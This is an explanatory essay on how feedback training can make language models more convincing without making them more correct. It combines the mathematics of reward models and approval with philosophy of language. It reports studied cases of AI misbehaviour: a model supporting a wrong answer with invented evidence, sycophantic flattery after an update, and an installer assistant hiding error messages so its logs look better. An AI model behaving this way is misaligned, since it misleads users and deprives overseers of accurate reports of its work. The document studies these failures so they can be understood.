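# Language models learning to convince evaluators rather than be correct

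## How assistants are trained on judgments of their answers

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them partly by having a person or another model grade their answers, and the training makes highly graded answers more likely. Graders make mistakes, and they may give a high grade to a wrong answer that looks right. A model trained on such grades may therefore learn to produce answers that look right without being correct more often.

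In an example from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a model trained on judgments of its answers had to answer a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. It chose the wrong option and supported it with evidence it had made up. The person checking the answer had the story but only three minutes to look through it, and accepted the argument, commenting that the evidence "directly states that Park's disguise was so good". An earlier version of the model, from before this training, had also chosen the wrong option and invented evidence, but the person checking that answer thought the evidence didn't support it at all.

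One pair of answers proves little, but it raises two questions. The first is whether training on judgments makes such cases more common, which experiments can settle. The second is whether an increase would show that the model aims to be believed, or only that people believe it. Answering the second question takes some philosophy of language as well as experiments, in particular J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker does in saying something and what the speaker brings about by saying it. Neither question makes much sense without some idea of how the training works.

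### From text prediction to preferred answers

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer splits an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a high probability to whichever token comes next in the text. Nobody grades the model's output at this stage, and the next token counts as correct even if the text is inaccurate.

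The resulting model continues documents, which is different from answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model, received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009.

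To turn this into an assistant, the developer next fine-tunes the model on demonstrations, which are questions paired with good answers written by people or other models. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but only its predictions of the answers' tokens now count. Roughly ten thousand demonstrations were enough for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT. Demonstrations teach the model to reply when asked something. But each one gives a single answer to copy and doesn't show what a better or worse answer would be.

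Comparisons come from evaluators. In the usual arrangement an evaluator sees a question and two answers to it and picks the better one, though some developers collect ratings of single answers instead. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. As Lambert describes it, this is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, a score, for each answer. The score connects to the evaluators' choices through a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model:

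$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, or prompt, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers. The left side is the probability that an evaluator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ (the sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to"). The reward model gives answer $y$ the score $r(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher has a chance of about 73%, and one that scores two points higher has a chance of about 88%.

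Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the evaluators' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, training reduces $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the answer the evaluator chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a hundred points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. No particular score therefore marks an answer as acceptable, let alone true. An evaluator who compares two wrong answers may still prefer one of them, and the reward model learns from that preference exactly as it does from any other.

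In the last step the assistant itself changes. It produces answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

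where $\pi$ stands for the assistant, treated as a set of probabilities over possible answers to $x$. The term with $\mathbb{E}$ is the average score of the answers it gives. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far those probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this step, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the movement counts against it. Developers include the penalty because the score is only a stand-in for what they want, and a model that chases it without restraint ends up with answers that score well and serve nobody.

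One variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the recorded comparisons. The whole family can be called "feedback training", since every version changes the assistant so that its answers do better with evaluators. Demonstrations push the model towards particular tokens one at a time, whereas feedback training works on whole answers and favours whatever made one beat another, including its tone, layout and air of confidence. Lambert says this stage mostly teaches style, along with preferences that are hard to quantify.

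### Correctness, the verdict and the score

Much of the later evidence depends on distinguishing three quantities that are easy to confuse. Wen and colleagues give each a symbol.

Correctness, written $R^*$, is whether the answer is right by a standard independent of the evaluator. For computer programs, that standard is a full set of tests. For the questions about long texts, three to five people working without a time limit had determined the right option in advance. This is still human judgment, but it came from other people under much better conditions than the evaluators had. Such a standard is also expensive, so developers rarely have one for the things they most want to train.

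The human verdict, $R^{\text{human}}$, is a particular person's judgment of an answer, made in the time available. A favourable verdict is called approval, and wrong answers can receive it as well as right ones.

The score used in training, $R^{\text{train}}$, is usually the output of the reward model, an automatic substitute for human graders. Reinforcement learning requires a grade for every new answer the assistant produces, and people are too slow and expensive to grade them all.

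The answer about Park's disguise scored zero for correctness but received a favourable verdict. The two can differ because people under time pressure miss errors, and a reward model trained on their verdicts can learn to miss the same kinds of errors. Raising the training score without achieving what the score was meant to measure is known as reward hacking. Most known examples are harmless in the sense that people notice them. Wen and colleagues mention an older summarising system that learned to score well on an automatic measure of word overlap while its summaries became barely readable, so anyone who looked at them could reject them. An answer that misleads both the reward model and the person is more worrying, but also harder to produce, because that person takes no part in the assistant's training and whatever the assistant learned from the score has to work on them too.

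Approval alone cannot show whether a model has learned to convince evaluators rather than be correct, since a model that improves will also win more approval. A better measure is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts as right. If an evaluator accepts four out of ten wrong answers, the false-positive rate is 40%.

Suppose a model gives twenty answers, ten right and ten wrong, and the evaluator accepts eight of the right ones and four of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 60% and the false-positive rate is 40%. After further training, approval rises to 70%. The model may have become more useful. It may now get fifteen answers right, with the evaluator accepting twelve of those and two of the five wrong ones, so that the false-positive rate is still 40%. Or the model may still get only ten right, with the evaluator accepting eight of those as before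 but now six of the ten wrong ones, which raises the false-positive rate to 60%. A developer who looks only at approval cannot tell these two models apart.

### Annotators, users and AI judges

The term "evaluator" covers people and programs in different positions. Paid annotators follow instructions. Those who checked answers about long texts for Wen and colleagues had the source text and earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for an incorrect one, so they had a reason to look for the truth and some means of finding it, but they lacked time. Their verdicts were used to test the model after training, not to train it. Testing is a separate job from supplying the judgments that a reward model learns from, though the same kind of person often does both.

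Users judge answers to their own questions. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. Wen and colleagues describe these voters as untrained, anonymous and likely to spend about a minute on the task. Users often ask because they don't know the answer, and their questions come with no reference text. They also have feelings about the answers they get. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it did so because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of accuracy. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added users' thumbs-up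 and thumbs-down clicks as a reward, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had previously limited sycophancy.

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's answers, or its own. It can grade as many answers as the training produces. It commonly uses a rubric, a list of criteria for the question. *DR Tulu* (2025) presents a model that writes research reports using web searches. A judge model gives each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and reinforcement learning raises the expected weighted total. Bluffing is harder when a criterion demands a specific fact than when the judge grades a general impression of quality. But the judge still has to decide whether the report meets the criterion, and if it consistently makes the same mistake, training will reward answers that benefit from it.

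### The rewards behind current assistants

Human preferences were central to this training in 2022 and are now one component of it. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook divides the training that follows pretraining into demonstrations, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last of these, a program checks the outcome, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 with a fully published recipe, used about a million demonstrations, then about a million preference pairs, then about ten thousand prompts with checkable answers. Since then, training with verifiable rewards has taken up a rapidly growing share of compute.

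According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can test, while reward models that learn from preferences apply almost anywhere but can be opaque. For open-ended tasks, developers have been turning to AI judges with rubrics, though *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

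*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its model of that name, describes training without a conventional reward model. DeepSeek used rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the network that writes the answers also grades them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves it in both roles with only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust. Other companies still rely on preference data to some degree. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the text in its training corpus. The makers of the leading commercial assistants do not release full training recipes, so the public does not know how much weight each kind of reward carries.

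The worry about convincing answers applies to the parts of this mixture that depend on an evaluator's approval: human preferences, the reward models that imitate them, and AI judges. It applies less where a program compares the result with a known solution. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make a similar distinction in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They argue that a checker that rewards wrong answers has been badly specified, whereas a reward model that favours agreeable answers may be accurately reproducing its raters' preferences. Even a sound checker usually grades only the final result, not the explanation around it. No checker exists for much of what people ask of an assistant, such as advice, summaries or an interpretation of a long document, so the reward has to come from someone's judgment or from a model of it.

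## The difference between informing and convincing

People use words such as "persuade" and "mislead" both for what a speaker was trying to do and for what happened to the listener, so these words tend to obscure the difference between aiming to be believed and merely being believed. Philosophers of language have distinguished the two since the 1950s, using examples of human speakers, who plainly have aims. Those examples leave open whether a chatbot performs acts of the same kind and whether training could give it an aim. Both questions depend on what it takes for a person to aim at being believed.

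### Saying, arguing, convincing

The usual vocabulary comes from J. L. Austin's *How to do things with Words* (1962), which describes three kinds of act that a single utterance can involve. In one of its examples, a man says to another, "Shoot her!" Saying these words with their ordinary meaning, and using "her" to refer to a particular woman, is the locutionary act. Urging, advising or ordering the other man to shoot is the illocutionary act. The words alone may not settle whether he was advising or ordering, so Austin distinguished their meaning from their force. If the speaker also persuaded the listener, that is a perlocutionary act, something a speaker brings about by speaking.

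The same scheme applies to assertions. Suppose a lawyer says that a signature is a forgery, argues that it is, and convinces the jury that it is. All three may describe the same minute of speech, but only the last depends on what the jurors end up thinking. Austin remarked that one can establish whether someone was arguing without asking whether he convinced anyone. A judge who hears what a speaker said should be able to tell which illocutionary acts he performed, but not which perlocutionary ones.

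Austin offered a rough test for distinguishing arguing or warning from convincing. In the right setting, people can argue or warn by saying "I argue that" or "I warn you that", but nobody can convince a listener by saying "I convince you that". Arguing and warning rely on shared conventions about what certain words count as, whereas convincing depends on how the listener responds, so almost any words might do it. Austin imagined someone convincing a man that a woman is an adulteress by asking whether it wasn't her handkerchief in another man's bedroom. A speaker may even convince someone without words, by gently swinging a big stick.

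An illocutionary act does need one effect on the audience, which Austin called uptake. A man has warned people only if they hear him, understand what he said and take it as a warning. They don't have to believe him or act on the warning.

### Effects that a speaker did not want

Austin distinguished an act's perlocutionary object, the effect that is its natural point, from a sequel, an effect that merely follows. The object of a warning is to alert someone to a danger. In his example, "I tried to warn him but only succeeded in alarming him", the speaker had hoped to alert him, and the alarm was a sequel. Deterrence is the object of saying "Do not do it", but it can also be the sequel of a remark that had some other point. For Austin, effects such as surprise and humiliation are always sequels, because there is no formula like "I humiliate you by" for performing an act whose point is to humiliate.

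A type of speech act can have a characteristic aim that a particular speaker doesn't share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* counts producing belief among the characteristic aims of assertion, and compares such an aim to the function of a biological trait. Wings are for flying, though some winged animals can't fly. Similarly, people sometimes assert things without trying to make anyone believe them, as when a suspect repeats an alibi that he knows the police have already rejected. Austin denied that "argue" always means "try to convince", or "warn" always "try to alarm". So even when an utterance is clearly an argument and the listener clearly accepts its conclusion, the speaker's own aim may be unclear.

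Austin noted that an intended effect may fail to occur, and that an effect may occur that the speaker did not intend or even intended to avoid. His definition is less clear on whether an unintended effect still makes a perlocutionary act. Ball, in *Speech Acts, Actions, and Events*, takes Austin's opening description to require intention, but argues that ordinary usage does not. Someone who argues for a conclusion so badly that he inadvertently convinces his audience of the opposite has still convinced them. Ball compares perlocutionary acts to homicide, which, unlike murder, includes unintended killings.

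"The speaker convinced her", like "the driver killed him", describes what happened and leaves open whether it was intended. The invented evidence about Park's disguise convinced the person who checked it, and this would be equally true if the answer had come from a liar, an honest person with a bad memory or a machine with no aims. Counting convinced evaluators, however many there are, therefore measures only an effect. Showing that the speaker aimed to convince them requires some further fact about the speaker.

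### Grice on meaning and Searle on understanding

Paul Grice, a colleague of Austin's at Oxford, put that further fact at the centre of his account of communication. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) begins with two senses of the verb "to mean". Spots can mean measles only if the patient has measles, but three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken and there are seats left. Grice wanted to explain the second sense, in which a person means something and may be wrong.

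Grice argued that meaning something takes more than intending an audience to believe it. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder intends the detective to believe that its owner is guilty, but he hasn't told the detective anything. Nor is it enough for the speaker to also intend the audience to recognise his intention. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants her to believe it, but he is showing her a fact rather than telling her one.

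Grice found what was missing by comparing a photograph with a drawing. If someone shows a husband a photograph of his wife in another man's arms, the photograph does its work whatever the husband thinks of the motive for showing it. It would have done the same had he come across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene is no evidence of anything unless he takes the person who drew it to be trying to inform him. Lecture notes from the University of Washington set out the resulting analysis as three intentions. A speaker who means that $p$, where $p$ stands for any claim, intends

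1. that the hearer believe $p$;
2. that the hearer recognise intention 1;
3. that the hearer base the belief on that recognition.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that Grice's analysis needed at least a fourth intention, that the hearer also recognise intention 2. Without it, a speaker could satisfy the analysis while keeping part of the plan secret.

Grice added a condition on how the belief comes about. The hearer's recognition of the speaker's intention must give him a reason to respond as the speaker wishes, and not simply cause the response. If a certain grunt made someone blush whenever he recognised that the grunter wanted him to, the grunt would still mean nothing, because he has no say in whether he blushes, whereas a hearer can refuse to believe. Grice also warned against supposing that speakers consciously plan every remark, since people intend things in speaking without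 first formulating the intention to themselves.

One well-known objection to Grice's account concerns teaching. A mathematics teacher who proves a theorem presumably wants her pupils to believe it because of the proof, not because they see that she wants them to, yet she still seems to mean what she says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this case and others in which people talk to infants or to photographs of the dead without expecting to produce any belief. These cases suggest that Grice described one central form of communication, in which a hearer takes a speaker's word for something, but not the only form.

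The American philosopher John Searle accepted much of this. In *What is a speech act?*, Searle (1965) contrasted two ways of getting someone to believe that he is French. He could speak French all the time, dress the part and show wild enthusiasm for de Gaulle, or he could say that he is French. Telling works by letting the listener recognise the speaker's intention, but a listener who recognised the intention behind the performance would become suspicious.

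But Searle thought that Grice had neglected the rules of language. He imagined an American soldier captured by Italian troops in the Second World War. The soldier wants them to think he is a German officer, but the only German he knows is a line from a poem he learned at school, "Kennst du das Land, wo die Zitronen blühen?" He recites it, hoping they will take him to be telling them he is a German officer. He has the intentions Grice required, yet he surely does not mean "I am a German officer" by a line that asks whether they know the land where the lemon trees bloom.

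The soldier's case also shows that Grice had built a perlocutionary effect into meaning, in this case getting the Italians to believe something. Sacramento State's *What is a Speech Act by John Searle*, a summary of the paper, quotes Searle's complaint that Grice fails to separate such effects from illocutionary ones. In his 1969 book *Speech Acts*, Searle concluded that the effect belonging to an illocutionary act is the hearer's understanding of it. Once the hearer recognises that a speaker is trying to tell him something, and exactly what, the speaker has told him, even if the hearer doesn't believe it.

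The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a necessary qualification. An attempt can fail even when the listener recognises it. If a man stammers and fumbles in his pocket for a ring, his companion may see that he is trying to propose, but he has not proposed until he actually asks. The speaker has to commit himself openly, as well as have an intention that others can detect. With that added, Searle's correction seems right. Whether someone has told, warned or argued does not depend on whether the listener comes to believe anything.

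People who inform others can still want to be believed. Someone who runs into the road and shouts that the bridge is down has told the driver so once the driver understands. But if the driver thinks it's a prank and keeps going, the warning has failed in its purpose.

### Wanting a belief only if it is true

Informing and convincing both aim at belief, so the difference can't be that an informer aims at truth and a convincer at belief. The man shouting about the bridge wants the driver to believe him as much as any swindler wants a victim to, and he may wave his arms and choose his words for their effect. Grice's analysis doesn't separate the two men either, because a liar, like an honest speaker, intends his listener to form a belief by recognising that intention.

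Someone trying to inform and someone trying to convince differ in what they want the listener to believe if the claim is false. If the bridge were standing, the man in the road would not want the driver to think it was down. Someone who wanted to keep traffic off the road for his own reasons would want the driver to think it was down whether or not it was. For a claim $p$, their preferences are:

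| | If $p$ is true | If $p$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| The informer wants the listener | to believe $p$ | not to believe $p$ |
| The mere convincer wants the listener | to believe $p$ | to believe $p$ |

An informative aim is for the listener to believe $p$ only if $p$ is true. The second row includes the word "mere" because an informer also tries to convince. An informative aim does not require a noble motive. A racing tipster who takes a share of his clients' winnings wants them to believe that a horse will win only if it will, because he earns money when they win.

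When $p$ is true, a speaker who wants to inform and one who only wants to convince both want the listener to believe $p$. They may use the same words, so we can't tell them apart by watching them tell the truth. We have to find out whether the speaker would still have said $p$ if it were false. The one who only wants to convince would have, while the one who wants to inform would have said something else or kept quiet.

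An honest person can fail this counterfactual test. Suppose a passer-by glances at a stopped clock and tells a stranger that it is ten past four, which happens to be true. He would still have said ten past four had it been half past five, so he fails the test, even though he only wanted to give the right time. A speaker can only act on what he believes, so a better test of his aim is what he would have said had he believed $p$ to be false. The passer-by passes this test, because he would not have said ten past four if he had thought it was some other time.

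Both versions are useful. Varying the facts shows whether what a speaker says depends on what is true, which a listener needs to know when deciding whether to rely on him. Varying the speaker's beliefs shows what he is trying to do, but this version is harder to apply because it requires some way of telling what he believes apart from what he says. It also assumes that he believes something, so it would give no clear result for a speaker who has never formed a view on the matter and doesn't care to, roughly what Harry Frankfurt called a bullshitter.

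### Four harder cases

A defence barrister tells a jury that her client was at home on the night of a burglary. She doesn't know whether he was. If he had been out, he might well have told her the same story, and she would have repeated it. She would still put his case if she privately came to doubt him, because that is her job. But if he admitted to her that he had been out, the rules of the profession in England would forbid her to mislead the court. She would have to drop the claim, though she could still argue that the prosecution had not proved its case. So she is a mere convincer only until she knows the claim is false. This is not a criticism of her. The jurors know what an advocate is for, another advocate is arguing the opposite, and the arrangement as a whole may serve the truth even though neither advocate's speech is meant to.

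A teacher tells nine-year-olds that the Earth travels round the Sun in a circle, though she knows the path is an ellipse. Taken literally, the test counts against her, because she says something she believes is false. But she wants the children to believe that the Earth stays at a roughly constant distance from the Sun, which is true, and she doesn't much care whether they think the circle is perfect. If the orbit were long and narrow, like that of many comets, she would have described it differently. The test therefore has to apply to the belief a speaker wants to produce, and her words are only a rough guide to that belief. This can be abused, since anyone caught in a falsehood can claim to have been simplifying. One check is to ask the speaker for more detail. A teacher will then correct the simplification, while someone who depends on the falsehood will try to protect it.

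A salesman tells a customer that a mattress will last fifteen years. The claim is true and he believes it, but he would have said the same of a mattress he expected to sag within two. He is a mere convincer whose product happens to be good. Nothing in this conversation reveals that, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as what he told customers last year when the stock was poor. The result of the test also depends on what one holds fixed when imagining a worse mattress. Another salesman might have refused to work for a firm that sold bad mattresses. Had this mattress been bad, he would have been working in a different shop and would not have made the false claim. Anyone applying the test therefore has to say whether the speaker keeps the same job, instructions and rewards.

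The last speaker lies but happens to say something true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* (1939), a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade has just moved to the cemetery, and the soldiers find him there. The prisoner's listeners end up with a true belief, and a tally of true and false statements would count in his favour. We can tell without a counterfactual that he wasn't aiming to inform them, because he believed his statement was false.

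He doesn't quite fit the table's second row, though, because his claim did depend on his beliefs. He wanted his captors to believe it because he thought it was false. Had he believed that his comrade was in the cemetery, he would presumably have named some other place. Captors who knew he was lying could have learned from him by ruling out the cemetery, provided he was well informed. They could learn nothing this way from a speaker who would make the same claim whatever he believed.

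### Plato and Habermas

Some 2,300 years earlier, Plato drew a related distinction, based on whether the listener gains knowledge or only belief. In his dialogue *Gorgias*, Socrates and the rhetoric teacher Gorgias agree that beliefs can be false but knowledge cannot, and that people who have learned something and people who merely believe it have both been persuaded. One kind of persuasion must therefore produce knowledge, and another must produce belief without it. Gorgias accepts that an orator in the law courts practises the second kind. Socrates adds that nobody could teach a large crowd about such weighty matters in a short time.

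In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that he has persuaded patients to accept medicine or surgery when his brother, a doctor, could not. Socrates concludes that, before an audience that doesn't know the subject, an orator who doesn't know it either will be more convincing than an expert. The orator doesn't need the facts, only a technique for appearing to know more than the people who have them.

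Plato identified two of the conditions under which a speaker can convince people without being right: the audience can't check the claim, and there is too little time to explain it. But his contrast has a serious weakness as an account of informing, because it classifies persuasion by its result, and honest speakers often produce only belief. The passer-by with a working clock gives the stranger no proof of the time. Gorgias may have supported his brother at the bedside only when the treatment was sound. If so, he aimed to inform, even though the patients understood nothing of medicine. If knowledge requires a grasp of the reasons, as the mathematics teacher hopes to give her pupils, then nearly everything people learn from one another comes from the orator's kind of persuasion.

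The alternative view is that a listener can come to know something by taking the word of a person who knows it. Ball takes this view and uses it to explain why assertion exists. The practice persists, he argues, because it sometimes benefits both parties, which happens when the speaker intends the hearer to believe something and the hearer gains knowledge by believing it. The hearer can gain knowledge this way only if the speaker already has it, so speakers have a standing reason, which other reasons may outweigh, to assert only what they know. Plato's distinction survives in a changed form, because whether a trusting listener ends up with knowledge or mere belief depends largely on the speaker's knowledge as well as his aim.

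The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas based the difference on how openly a speaker pursues an aim. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) he distinguished communicative action, in which people coordinate by reaching an understanding, from strategic action, in which a speaker tries to influence others to get some result. In communicative action, a speaker claims that what he says is true, that he is entitled to say it and that he is sincere, and he must give reasons to a listener who disputes any of this. In concealed strategic action, a speaker seems to be doing the same but pursues an effect he could not achieve if he admitted to it. Habermas at first included perlocutionary aims, the effects a speaker wants to have on a listener by saying something, in this category. He allowed that a person might conceal such an aim even from himself, and he treated this self-deception separately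 from deliberate manipulation.

Searle's man who acts French would fit the description, since he fails once others recognize his aim. But many perlocutionary aims can succeed even when the audience knows about them. A doctor can tell a smoker, "I am going to frighten you", and then do it with accurate figures. Everyone in the courtroom knows that the barrister wants to convince. Critics raised cases like these, and Habermas later revised his account of perlocutionary effects. A speaker with a hidden aim can still care about the truth. For example, a woman might tell a rival at work about a vacancy in another city because she secretly hopes he will move there. She wants him to believe in the vacancy only if it exists, because he can't leave for a job that doesn't exist.

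A speaker has to hide his aim when he relies on the listener's trust and would make the claim whether or not it was true. In the cases that interested Grice, the listener believes something because he thinks the speaker is trying to inform him. If a salesman admitted that he would call the mattress durable whatever it was made of, the customer would lose that reason to believe him and would have to judge by pressing the springs. The doctor can admit that she wants to frighten her patient, because the figures still give him a reason to be afraid. The barrister can also be open about her aim, as long as she asks the jury to believe the evidence and not her.

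## How approval can rise without correctness

Feedback training rewards a model for being believed, whether or not it is right. The model can therefore gain approval by becoming more accurate or by making its wrong answers more convincing, and simple arithmetic gives the gain from each.

### The arithmetic of approval

Let $a$ be a model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. Let $t$ be the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts, and let $f$ be the false-positive rate. Accepted right answers make up $at$ of all answers and accepted wrong ones make up $(1-a)f$, so

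$$\text{approval} = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Suppose half of the answers are right, and the evaluator accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Approval is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. Three different changes would each raise it to 0.65:

| Change | Approval afterwards |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 |
| The false-positive rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 |
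| The evaluator accepts every right answer | 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 |

Approval could rise because clearer explanations help the evaluator recognise right answers, so a model that becomes more convincing isn't necessarily misleading anyone. Whether it is misleading depends on whether its new style leads the evaluator to accept more right answers, more wrong answers or both, and a developer can only find out by checking some of the answers independently.

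Approval can exceed accuracy only by a limited amount. Subtracting $a$ from both sides of the identity gives

$$\text{approval} - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \le 1-a$$

The first term on the right counts wrong answers that the evaluator accepts, and the second counts right answers that the evaluator rejects. Since $f$ is at most 1 and the second term can only reduce the total, the excess can't be larger than $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time can have an approval rate at most five percentage points above its accuracy. Zhou (2026) derives the same bound for AI judges in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* and finds large gaps mainly where a model got most of its answers wrong. The gap can be small even when the evaluator judges poorly. If half the answers are right and the evaluator accepts 60% of those and 40% of the others, approval equals accuracy,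 but two in five of the evaluator's verdicts are wrong.

The identity also shows how much each change raises approval. Raising accuracy by one percentage point adds $t-f$ points of approval, while raising the false-positive rate by one point adds $1-a$. In the example, each adds half a point at first. Once the false-positive rate has reached 0.5, a point of accuracy adds only 0.3, but a further point on the false-positive rate still adds 0.5. So as a model gets better at passing off wrong answers, it gains less approval from becoming more accurate. Higher accuracy likewise reduces the gain from passing off wrong answers. At 90% accuracy, a point on the false-positive rate adds only 0.1.

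### Hard questions and a robot hand

The result depends on more than payoffs, because training can reinforce only the answers that a model produces. If a question is so hard that only 10 answers in 100 are right, an evaluator with the same habits as before accepts 8 of those and 27 of the 90 wrong ones. Each right answer is still more likely to be approved than each wrong one, but 27 of the 35 rewarded answers are wrong, and training strengthens whatever they have in common. If the question is also hard for the evaluator to check, $f$ will be even higher.

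Approval also depends on what the evaluator can see. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and usually took three to five seconds to choose the better one. OpenAI's announcement of this research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes the early case that people usually cite. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

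Some of this robot's movements happened to look like grasping from the camera's position. People preferred the clips that showed those movements, so training made them more frequent. There is no reason to think the robot had any model of what its evaluators believed.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this kind of case into a mathematical model. In it, an assistant acts and produces a sequence of events $s$, which has some true value $G(s)$ to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, and several different sequences may produce the same log. From the log the evaluator forms a belief about what happened, which assigns a probability to each possible sequence. The apparent value of $s$ is the average of the true values under that belief:

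$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

Here $B$ is the evaluator's belief. The evaluator compares apparent values according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and ordinary RLHF treats the resulting choices as if they reflected true values. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF therefore favours the behaviour, or policy, with the highest average apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}$, even though the developer wanted the one with the highest average true value, $J$.

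The evaluator can overestimate or underestimate what the assistant did. The overestimation error of a sequence is $\max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, and the underestimation error is $\max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. Averaging these over everything a policy does gives $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$. Lang and colleagues then define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** $\bar{E}^+$ is higher than under the reference policy, and so is $J_{\text{obs}}$. The assistant looks better while the evaluator overestimates it more.
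- **Overjustification:** $\bar{E}^-$ is lower than under the reference policy, and so is $J$. The assistant corrects an unduly low opinion of its work, but does worse work in order to do so.

They prove that if each sequence of events always produces the same observation, at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF selects a suboptimal policy over a truly optimal one that looks worse. Neither definition mentions intention. "Deceptive" here describes a pattern of errors and scores, which the robot hand could fit.

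The main example is an assistant that installs software. It installs the drivers for a graphics card and then may try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on the card. The evaluator reads a log of the results, but the assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If CUDA then fails to install, the log looks exactly as it would if the assistant had stopped after the drivers.

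Installing the drivers alone is worth 1 point, and installing both is worth 11. A failed CUDA installation that appears in the log is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5, because the evaluator dislikes concealment. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Suppose also that, on seeing a log that doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped early and that it hid a failure. Such a log then has an apparent value of −2, the average of 1 and −5. The policies compare as follows:

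| What the assistant does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects for suppressing errors because that looks best to the evaluator, even though logging them is best. Mild suspicion doesn't prevent this, because a hidden failure looks better than a logged one unless the evaluator is more than five-sixths sure that silence means a hidden failure. If a hidden failure is worse than a logged one by $c$ points, the threshold is $5/(5+c)$, so an evaluator who minds concealment more needs less suspicion to prefer the logged failure.

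Heavy suspicion creates the other failure. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after the drivers, but the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping has an apparent value of −4.4, while trying the installation and logging the likely error has a true and apparent value of −2.5. RLHF therefore favors attempting an installation that will probably fail, only because the attempt shows that the assistant isn't hiding a failure.

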